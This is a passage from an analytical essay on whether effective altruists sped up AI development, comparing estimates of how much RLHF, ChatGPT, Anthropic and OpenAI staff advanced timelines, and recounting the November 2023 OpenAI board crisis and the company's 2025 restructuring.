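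Other people were scaling too, but GPT-3 was 16 times larger than T5. Hao thinks such a big jump could only have happened at OpenAI. Ngo thinks she underestimates how quickly computing power gets cheaper, since many companies could have afforded a few years later what only OpenAI could afford in 2020. Hao's evidence is good support for the claim that the jump would have come later without OpenAI, but it can't show that nobody else would ever have made it. It is much harder to estimate how long the delay would have been.

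Amodei's own share is also uncertain. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all wanted a very large model, so OpenAI would almost certainly have built one without him. But it might have been smaller, or have come after more gradual steps, as some of his colleagues wanted. His insistence on using all 10,000 chips is the clearest recorded case of a safety-minded leader speeding things up.

The evidence that RLHF built on earlier work is strong. Christiano and colleagues cite many studies, going back to 2009, in which researchers trained systems on human ratings or choices. They write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two papers from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was to make it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. Someone else would surely have done this eventually. Christiano says that the more useful RLHF became, the more certain it was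 that others would develop it.

Yet for five years, hardly anyone outside this circle did so for general chatbots. Before ChatGPT, the leading efforts were at OpenAI, among former OpenAI staff at Anthropic, and under Irving at DeepMind. Companies that cared only about profit could have copied the method from the published paper. They may not have realised its value until they saw ChatGPT, in which case the safety researchers gave the industry a working example as well as an idea.

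### The departure that created Anthropic

By late 2020, Amodei and several colleagues had lost faith in Altman. Hao reports that some of them told individual members of OpenAI's board that Altman had already made up his mind about the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3, but had led people who disagreed to believe they still had a say. They thought making decisions this way could one day be catastrophic. People close to Dario and Daniela Amodei told Hao that the two described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

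Dario Amodei first approached Kaplan, an old friend and former roommate, about leaving. He then raised the idea with his sister and the policy director Jack Clark, and with a small group of others. Their own research on scaling laws implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, so a new company would soon be unable to catch up. One of those who left told Hao, "We're on a clock."

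Anthropic's founders have described the split as a disagreement about safety. Hao agrees, but thinks it was also about power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. The two motives are hard to separate in someone who believes that the wrong person in charge could cause a disaster. Musk and Altman had reasoned in much the same way about Google five years earlier.

Ngo objects that Amodei's push to get OpenAI ahead helped create the problem that Anthropic then set out to solve by racing against OpenAI. That seems right about GPT-3, but by the end of 2020 nobody could undo it. Starting a competitor was only one option for the people who left. Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time and went back to theoretical research.

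## Estimates of how much time was lost

Christiano's "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, from 2017 to 2020, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thinks this probably put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not in the top ten.

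Habryka thinks the movement as a whole shortened AI timelines far more. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a LessWrong post by Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace, which credits EA and rationalist ideas with a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". The passage gives no number, but a reader who had overheard an earlier conversation had the impression that "quite large" meant perhaps more than a decade, rather than 6 to 48 months. This secondhand report of a hunch deserves little weight, but it shows how widely the guesses vary. The estimates backed by some reasoning cover much smaller things than the whole movement.

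### ChatGPT and the $10 billion

The most detailed attempt comes from an argument between Christiano and Habryka in early 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. Habryka said that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He thought this was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. Christiano called the figure unreasonable and asked how much investment there was in total. Habryka answered roughly as follows:

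1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion. About $100 billion went to start-ups and new organisations, and companies such as Google and Microsoft spent the rest internally.
2. Investment varies by about 50% from year to year, or $100–250 billion.
3. About half of that variation, $50–125 billion, depends on which products succeed.
4. ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years, so it could easily account for 8–20% of that half, which is $10 billion.

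Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. Adding $10 billion to a total of $200–500 billion is an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was "probably happy to agree" to that.

He also withdrew part of his complaint that Habryka's method would assign more total credit than there was. Independent causes partly cancel out, because some push investment up while others push it down. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each would produce that much variation, since √(100 × 10²) = 100. Many effects as big as the one Habryka claimed could therefore coexist.

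Another reader thought the total was much too high. At $900,000 per worker including equipment, four big companies investing $50 billion each would have needed about 55,000 people apiece on AI, out of workforces of 100,000 to 200,000. The reader guessed that all the big companies together had invested $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives $150 billion and raises ChatGPT's share to about 7%, so even a large mistake in the total doesn't change the answer much.

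### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2–5% would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He said the effect depends on factors such as how fast investment was already growing and how quickly extra money stops being useful, but he didn't show a calculation.

A crude estimate assumes that progress is exactly proportional to spending, so 2–5% more spending for one year would bring progress forward by 7 to 18 days. Christiano's figure is lower, presumably because he expects the extra money to buy less than the average dollar does. If the increase lasted ten years, the same method would give two to six months. The estimate depends more on how long the extra investment lasts, and how much of it would have arrived anyway, than on whether the first year's figure was $10 billion or $15 billion.

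For the whole release of ChatGPT, including effects other than investment, Christiano's estimate was one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money would do more damage than average because much of it would go directly towards AGI, and he multiplied by three to five. If effects scale in proportion, the results are:

| What changed | Christiano's estimate | Multiplied by three to five |
|---|---|---|
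| 2–5% more investment, for one year | Less than 1 week | Less than 3–5 weeks |
| 2–5% more total investment | 1–2 weeks | 3–10 weeks |
| The whole release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 3–20 weeks |

The middle row is the fairest use of the multiplier, because Habryka meant it for money and some of the release's effects didn't involve money. His own final estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, which is higher than 3 to 10 because he expected the first wave of investment to attract more and allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so on his numbers RLHF accounts for at least four to eight weeks of the lost time.

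Christiano also thought that, without ChatGPT, people would probably have noticed how good language models had become when GPT-4 was released about 15 weeks later. If he is right, ChatGPT drew the attention of investors and rivals about 15 weeks early, and the top of Habryka's range would mean that it brought AGI forward by at least that long. That seems too high, because researchers at OpenAI and Google would have kept working during those weeks anyway. It could be right only if a small head start grows over time.

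### Whether a head start grows

In the 2023 post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, staff at the AI safety company Conjecture drew AI progress as an exponential curve and warned that a small early speedup could make a catastrophe happen much sooner.

Several readers replied that this isn't how exponentials work. Suppose that AI's capability doubles every year, and a discovery suddenly makes every system 10% more capable. Each later milestone then arrives earlier by

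log₂(1.1) = 0.14 years

or about seven weeks. The gap in capability keeps growing, but the gap in time stays at seven weeks, whether the discovery comes in 2018 or 2028. The Conjecture graph showed a dramatic effect because its "small" push was equal to between a third and a half of all the progress left before the catastrophe.

One reader suggested that the argument might work if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as AI improves. In the simplest version, the time left before capability becomes infinite is inversely proportional to current capability, so a 10% improvement divides the remaining time by 1.1. That removes about 11 months if ten years are left, but only about two months if two years are left. An early push would then do far more harm than a late one. This model could fit a world in which AI does much of the research on AI, but in 2018 it did almost none,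 so the model is a strange one to apply to GPT-2.

A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, reported in the discussion that a large advance in a technology seemed not to affect its later rate of progress. The work was unpublished and used a small dataset without rigorous statistics.

Christiano thinks early AI progress usually brings later progress forward by a smaller amount. In his reply to the Conjecture post, he found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced in 2023 would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. Making better chips, training new researchers and building products all take time, and a more impressive chatbot speeds them up only partly. The world would lose a year early on and get half a year back later. If a year close to the arrival of dangerous AI is worth twice as much for safety as an early one, the acceleration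 does no net harm.

By this reasoning, Christiano thought faster progress had probably switched from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, while the Conjecture staff put the change at about GPT-2. The difference matters for the movement's record because its members helped build both models. If Christiano's date is right, most of their early work on scaling came before faster progress became harmful. But that date is hard to reconcile with his August 2022 comment that OpenAI's early acceleration did more harm than good. He may have changed his mind, or the harm and benefit may be so close that he could judge it either way.

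### OpenAI's staff, OpenAI itself and Anthropic

Estimates for the effect of a whole group or company are much larger. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed in July 2023 that people with EA or longtermist motives who worked at OpenAI had sped up timelines by six months to three years. He was answering Remmelt Ellen's EA Forum question, *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023). He said his estimate was higher than most people he talked to believed, but didn't explain how he got it.

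In his later essay on Anthropic's founders, Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. A LessWrong user who tried to weigh OpenAI's harms and benefits estimated three to seven years, but admitted to "just eyeballing" the number. The user reasoned that few organisations could have bet on scaling GPT-2 into GPT-3 and on RLHF, and that even fewer would have wanted to.

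In the same discussion, someone else thought Google and others had been only about six months from releasing their own chatbots. The two estimates can both be true because they apply to different scenarios. The six-month estimate applies if only ChatGPT is removed from late 2022, when GPT-3 was already famous and Google had built PaLM, a very powerful language model that it hadn't released as a product. If OpenAI had never existed, nobody at Google would have seen GPT-3, and the estimate of three to seven years applies to that scenario.

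An earlier chatbot also doesn't necessarily mean an earlier AGI. The LessWrong user described two extremes. If AGI arrives as soon as computing power is cheap enough, OpenAI only showed people earlier what was coming. If AGI depends on a series of discoveries, making one of them early brings forward everything after it. The user thought the second was closer to reality. Christiano's rule that a year of acceleration now brings AGI forward by half a year falls between the two, and would reduce three to seven years to roughly one and a half to three and a half.

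Another participant doubted that OpenAI had used up much useful time, because alignment research done before anyone understood language models would mostly have been a dead end. But if language models always arrive roughly the same number of years before AGI, as the first user suspected, researchers would have had those useful years whenever the models arrived.

In mid-2023, a critic guessed that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had sped up the arrival of transformative AI by three to five months, mainly because competition had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. A defender of careful AI companies replied that it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months early would bring transformative AI forward by as much, since OpenAI and its main rivals already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. The defender added that the earlier releases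 also drew politicians' attention sooner, which offsets some of the harm for anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down. The critic answered that earlier releases attract investment and talent, so three to five months was a minimum. This repeats the Conjecture argument and depends on the same kind of growth.

| What would have to be missing | What would then come later | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
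| Christiano's work at OpenAI | Powerful AI | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1–4 weeks (Christiano) or 8–16 weeks (Habryka) |
| Anthropic, over nine months in 2022–23 | Transformative AI | 3–5 months (a critic) |
| EA-motivated staff at OpenAI | AGI, presumably | 6 months to 3 years (Greenblatt) |
| OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years (Ellen) or 3–7 years (a LessWrong user) |

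These estimates should not be added together because they overlap. Most of the three to five months attributed to Anthropic comes from the earlier release of ChatGPT, an OpenAI product, and everything in the first two rows also happened inside OpenAI. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because people were trying to measure different things. For example, Christiano and Greenblatt could both be right if dozens of people each sped up AI by a few days and a few leaders sped it up by far more.

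### What 5% more attention to alignment would have to buy

Greenblatt, who admired Open Philanthropy's grant, would have accepted a 0.001% faster race in exchange for 5% more focus on alignment. Over ten years, 0.001% is about 53 minutes, so it's hard to disagree. His critic, Nick Laing, replied that a speed-up of perhaps 0.1%, or a little under four days in ten years, would do more harm than the extra 5% did good. Laing was unsure enough that a decent counterargument could have changed his mind.

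Laing's instinct can be checked against an estimate from Christiano's reply to the Conjecture post. Christiano guessed that speeding up capabilities by a month does about ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. Safety research is only one of many ways the world prepares for AI, and faster capabilities leave less time for all of them. He thought the ratio had been much lower in the past, when few other useful preparations were happening.

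Suppose that 5% more focus means 5% more safety research at OpenAI. If OpenAI does a share w of the world's safety research, and the harm ratio is C, the trade breaks even at

speed-up = 5% × w / C

With a fifth of the world's safety research at OpenAI and a ratio of ten, the answer flips at exactly Laing's 0.1%. Other assumptions move it, and the table shows the break-even speed-up over ten years:

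| OpenAI's share of safety research | Harm ratio of 2 | Harm ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25% (9 days) | 0.05% (2 days) |
| 20% | 0.5% (18 days) | 0.1% (4 days) |
| 50% | 1.25% (46 days) | 0.25% (9 days) |

The grant could plausibly pass this test if it produced the 5%, because it probably had little effect on OpenAI's speed. The staff are much less likely to pass. If they sped AI up by six months, which is 5% of ten years, they would have had to make the whole world's safety research 10% faster for a decade to break even at a harm ratio of 2. If they sped it up by three years, the required increase is 60%. At a harm ratio of 10, the two figures become 50% and 300%. Greenblatt can be right that the staff did more good than harm only if their influence on safety was enormous or a month of early acceleration does very little harm.

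Christiano used the same ratio to ask whether ordinary safety research does more harm than good by accidentally improving AI. He multiplied three numbers:

- safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, at 1–10%;
- how much each one speeds up capabilities, compared with someone who works on capabilities directly, at 10%;
- the harm ratio, at 10.

The product is 0.01 to 0.1, so the accidental harm cancels only 1–10% of the benefit. He noted that many people in the safety community would put the second number nearer 100%, and that some seem to think good alignment work speeds up capabilities ten times as much as ordinary capabilities work. If safety researchers are a tenth of the field, the harm could equal the benefit at 100% and reach ten times the benefit at the higher figure.

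Christiano's 10% seems reasonable for a typical safety researcher in 2023, but he wasn't counting people who deliberately worked on advancing AI. The people who trained GPT-3 were far from typical. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that helping to create AI companies should also count as capabilities work, and that the safety community would then have done a very significant share of it over the past decade. If a dozen researchers did most of the accelerating, an average over hundreds doesn't show how much they contributed.

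### Why the numbers are so soft

No one can observe what would have happened in 2022 without ChatGPT. The closest thing to a control case was Sydney, the badly behaved chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, but one chatbot with an unknown training method can't settle how much RLHF mattered. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka took its failure as evidence that the best alternative to RLHF gave a product too unreliable to sell, which would mean RLHF had mattered a great deal. But another commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF didn't, so Microsoft may have just done a poor job.

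Most of the estimates also fit the interests or existing views of the people who made them. Christiano helped invent RLHF and estimated that it sped up AI by a few days. Habryka, who had argued for two years that RLHF would help companies sell AI, gave a larger estimate. Ellen wants the safety community to stop supporting AI companies. Greenblatt's estimate deserves somewhat more weight because he thought effective altruists were right to work at OpenAI and still gave one of the largest speed-ups.

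The estimates in weeks or months largely leave out the effects of racing. Habryka worried most about the number of companies ChatGPT had drawn in, and expected AI to be harder to regulate with Google and Microsoft both betting on it. One reader thought regulation might instead become easier, since giant companies often welcome rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Christiano also suggested that more people entering the field probably mattered more than the lost weeks, but neither he nor Habryka tried to quantify the effect.

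## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI makes most sense if a board seat gave safety-minded people real influence over the company. Directors with ties to effective altruism openly tested their power only once. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to reinstate him, and the two with those ties, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were set to leave the board.

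### Who controlled OpenAI

On paper, OpenAI's original nonprofit controlled the business. The nonprofit set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit wholly owned a second company, which controlled the for-profit one. The nonprofit's board could also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI.

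The rules were meant to stop directors from putting profit first. OpenAI said of its 2019 structure that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the business at one time, and that only directors without a stake could vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and the nonprofit would receive the rest.

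By late 2023, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied the computing power for its models (Fortune (2023)), but it still had no seat on the board. *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino (2023)) explained that the directors could dismiss Altman without the consent of Microsoft or anyone else. Altman cited this power to reassure people, telling Bloomberg in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important.

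But OpenAI couldn't operate without its researchers or Microsoft's computers, and the board controlled neither. The researchers could resign at any time, and many had a financial stake in the company's success.

### The six directors

Holden Karnofsky, who took the board seat that came with the 2017 grant, left in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* describes how more departures left the board with six people by November 2023.

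| Director | Position | Ties to effective altruism | Position on the dismissal | On the board after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None formal | Dismissed | No, but returned in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | None known | Lost his seat | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | None formal | In favour, then changed sides | No |
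| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Weak and disputed | In favour | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Former employee of Open Philanthropy | In favour | No |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Former trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism | In favour | No |

People disagreed about how many of the directors were effective altruists. The news site Semafor counted three with "deep ties" to the movement, including D'Angelo, in an article that Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* examines. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* found links to the movement in all four who dismissed Altman. But OpenAI's spokesman had told VentureBeat that none of the directors were effective altruists.

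Two of the four directors, Toner and McCauley, are most reasonably counted as members of the movement. Both had held posts at organisations that exist to pursue its aims. D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, but these are business connections. Sutskever worried about superintelligence, as many people at OpenAI did, without belonging to the movement.

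Toner and McCauley could not have dismissed Altman alone, because that took four of the board's six votes. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year beforehand. He had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which became possible only when other directors left. The movement's two seats mattered because the board had shrunk and one of OpenAI's founders had turned against Altman.

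### From the dismissal to the return

On Friday, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work (OpenAI (2023)). It gave no examples. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he quit within hours (Fortune (2023)). Microsoft's leaders had heard the news one minute before the public did.

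On Saturday, Microsoft joined other investors in pushing for Altman's return. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without him and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also talked to Anthropic's leaders about a merger.

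The directors held out through Sunday and replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. On Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company (DW's *Ousted OpenAI chief Sam Altman to join Microsoft*).

The same day, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless the board reinstated them and resigned. They told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" (Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). Around 500 people had signed by the morning, and 747 out of 770, or 97%, had signed by the end of Monday (The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023)). Sutskever signed too, leaving D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as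 the only directors still resisting the demands.

The directors agreed to rehire Altman on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, named the new board in messages to staff. Taylor would chair it, and the other two members were the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman wrote that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers.

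The old directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman initially had to stay off the board, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman kept his seat, and the new board promised an independent review. Altman rejoined the board less than four months later.

### What the review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the board had dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also concluded that the board's statement on 17 November had accurately given its reasons.

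The lawyers criticised the board for dismissing Altman hastily, without investigating fully, warning the people who most needed to know or letting him answer its concerns. They concluded that the board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024)).

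This is useful evidence, but OpenAI never published the full report (OODA Loop (2024)). Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he had to leave would have been very awkward for them. They had much less reason to defend the directors they had replaced, so the finding that those directors acted in good faith is easier to believe than the verdict on Altman.

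### What the directors and Sutskever have said since

Toner's account is consistent with the board's original statement. In video testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she attributed the board's decision to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to any single cause (Fortune (2026)). She said the process began partly because Sutskever came to her with his concerns. On a podcast in 2024, she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

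According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety committee had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later found out that it had approved only one.

McCauley has said much less in public. She and Toner wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that senior leaders at OpenAI had privately brought them serious complaints about Altman. They concluded from their experience that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves with so much money to be made. Neither presented the dismissal as an attempt to slow AI down.

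The most detailed evidence comes from Sutskever, who isn't an effective altruist. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony from October 2025, he says he didn't show Altman the memo because he feared that Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", referring to the discussions about Altman's future. He sent the memo in a self-deleting email and wrote a separate memo about Brockman.

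The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever didn't check her stories with the other people involved. In one section, for example, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about sending a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to a safety board. Sutskever never asked Kwon, and he admitted under questioning that he hadn't known whether Altman wanted the model to go through the safety board. He also hadn't spoken to several other people named in the memo because, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

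Murati's stories may still have been true. She worked closely with Altman and kept records, and Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that she and Sutskever had discussed removing him "for a long time". But the board was about to dismiss one of the best-known executives in the world, and much of its written evidence came from this one colleague, who then signed the letter asking for his return.

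Sutskever had reasons to favor OpenAI when he testified. He still owned part of the company, his stake had risen in value, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned him, he criticized the board as rushed and inexperienced, which suited them. He had no such motive to stand by the accusation that Altman had lied, but he confirmed it had been his view.

Musk's lawsuit made much of this evidence public but didn't settle whether Altman had been dishonest. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. He sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and a court order unwinding the for-profit structure (Fortune (2026)). On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI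 in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jurors therefore never considered whether OpenAI had done anything wrong (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*).

### Candor or ideology

The evidence mostly points against the claim, made in some coverage at the time, that Altman's dismissal was an effective altruist plot against a company that was moving too fast. Sutskever wanted Altman gone long before the independent directors agreed to act, and the complaints came from OpenAI's own executives. D'Angelo, a technology executive with little connection to the movement, voted with the others and stayed on the new board. Doubts about Altman's honesty are the reason given for the dismissal in the public statement, the lawyers' review and Toner's testimony.

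However, safety and honesty are harder to separate than the review suggests, because two of the alleged lies were about whether models had gone through safety checks. A director who can't trust the chief executive's account of those checks can't oversee safety, whatever she thinks about the pace of AI. Toner and McCauley may have taken such lies more seriously than a typical director would, because they thought AI could cause a catastrophe.

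The talks with Anthropic are the best evidence for the ideological explanation. Sutskever testified that Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had suggested it. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and were excited by the idea, but they raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal, but he recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all.

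OpenAI's lawyer connected this to Toner's former employer, Open Philanthropy, and to Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. In October 2023, Toner had also co-written an academic paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar one. Altman told her the paper had harmed OpenAI. Sutskever thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and at one point supported removing her from the board.

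Those ties probably made it easier for the board to turn to Anthropic once OpenAI was in crisis, but they don't show that Toner dismissed Altman to help Anthropic. By Sutskever's account, the merger proposal came up on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, and a board that had planned one in advance would presumably have dealt with the practical obstacles first. The dispute over the paper could have given Toner a personal reason to want Altman gone, but it can't explain why Sutskever, who had sided with Altman about the paper, also wanted him gone.

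Toner's remark about destroying the company was a fair reading of OpenAI's founding purpose, though it sounds fanatical and was a terrible way to persuade worried executives. The nonprofit's mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, and its directors had no duty to keep the company alive if it was working against that goal. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he didn't think those circumstances existed in November 2023.

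### Why the board's power ran out

The directors made several mistakes that could have lost them the fight even against a weaker opponent. They didn't prepare Microsoft, and they showed the staff no evidence, so employees had only one vague sentence to weigh against a leader they knew. Sutskever hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

Better preparation would have been risky because every extra person who knew about the plan could have warned Altman, and Sutskever believed that Altman would have shut the discussions down. The directors might have done better by interviewing more witnesses and getting a commitment from Murati, who already knew about the complaints. But it is hard to see how they could have asked for Microsoft's support in secret when Microsoft's investment depended so heavily on Altman.

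Microsoft's job offer was probably decisive. If the three remaining directors had refused to give in and all 747 people who signed the letter had left, the board would have kept control of an organisation with 23 employees. The others would have built much the same systems at Microsoft, with the same computers and no nonprofit board overseeing them. Destroying OpenAI could have served its mission only if the work had stopped, or at least slowed a lot, but Microsoft had offered to continue it.

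Toby Ord, one of effective altruism's founders, said that the board had the power on paper, but that much of it in fact lay with "Altman personally, and the employees and Microsoft" (DailyAI's *Recent events at OpenAI have highlighted the ideologies of "effective altruism"*). Jaan Tallinn thought the crisis had exposed the weakness of voluntary schemes like OpenAI's.

This is evidence against the idea that a grant can buy control of an AI company. As OpenAI became more important, it became more dependent on Microsoft and more valuable to its employees, so the board lost power when that power would have mattered most. A board seat may have been worth much more in 2018, when OpenAI had no for-profit company and relied on donations.

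The crisis was only loosely connected to the grant. Karnofsky had left the board about two years earlier, and it isn't clear how much the grant had to do with Toner's or McCauley's appointment. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence through regular conversation with OpenAI's leaders about safety, which the crisis didn't test. A director can have that influence without winning a vote. But the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, so it evidently wasn't getting much information about the company's most important decisions.

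The crisis is also only one case, and an unusually hard one. The directors faced a very popular chief executive, and a rich company was ready to hire everyone who followed him. A board might have more success blocking the release of a dangerous model, for example, because employees would have less reason to revolt and might even agree. Anthropic has a different safeguard, a trust that can choose most of its directors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the company's stock market listing to put increasing pressure on this arrangement.

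Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* argued that the board had botched its job but that someone still had to do it. This seems right. The founders chose a nonprofit because they didn't want one profit-seeking company to control superintelligence, and the directors' failure didn't make that worry less reasonable.

### Whether the attempt backfired

After the crisis, both directors with ties to effective altruism left OpenAI's board, and Sutskever, who had started the effort to remove Altman, lost his seat too. Altman returned with the support of almost the whole company, but by May 2024 several prominent insiders had quit, some of them accusing OpenAI of abandoning its principles (Fortune (2024)). Sutskever also left that month, though he testified that he did so because he had a big new idea that suited a new company better.

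The movement's reputation also suffered. Semafor wrote that effective altruists seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms", and many people came to believe that the movement had nearly wrecked a successful company over science-fiction fears. The collapse of FTX a year earlier made this story more plausible. The criticism was partly unfair, since the directors had acted mainly because they doubted Altman's honesty, but they had invited speculation by explaining so little.

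Toner and McCauley might not have stayed on the board even if they had done nothing. Altman had already discussed Toner's removal with Sutskever, and new appointments could have left her and McCauley easily outvoted. The movement may therefore have lost a few months or years of modest influence, rather than lasting control, when the attempt to remove Altman failed. The directors may have known that their majority was temporary, which would help explain why they hurried.

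Critics of the attempt could also blame it for what happened to OpenAI's structure. In late 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional for-profit company (The Fletcher School). On 28 October 2025, after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI completed the change. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership as follows:

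| Owner | Share of the company |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% |

The Foundation can also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. But investors' profits are no longer capped. Under the old rules, investors could keep up to 100 times their original stake, and the rest went to the nonprofit (Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). If a $1 million stake had grown to $1 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $900 million. Under the new rules, the investor would keep the full $1 billion, and the Foundation would benefit only from its own shares.

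Control changed less than ownership. The Foundation still appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. A committee of its board oversees safety across the organisation, and the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a voting director of the company. But most of the other directors sit on both boards, so they are largely supervising themselves.

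The failed dismissal probably didn't cause the restructuring. OpenAI needed enormous sums for computing power, and investors who supply that much generally want ordinary shares. If Toner and McCauley had stayed on the board, they might have bargained for stricter terms, but they couldn't have stopped the change with two votes. The attorneys general, who could have gone to court, probably had more power over the outcome than any director.

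In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. He will also attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer (OpenAI Foundation). His appointment weakens the argument that the crisis permanently excluded safety-minded people, although the board had gone almost three years without a director with ties to effective altruism.

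Christiano is one of eleven directors, including Altman, and has a smaller share of the votes than Toner and McCauley had. He joined because he thinks the danger is now acute. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also warned against treating his appointment as an endorsement, and asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

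## Evidence that involvement made AI development safer

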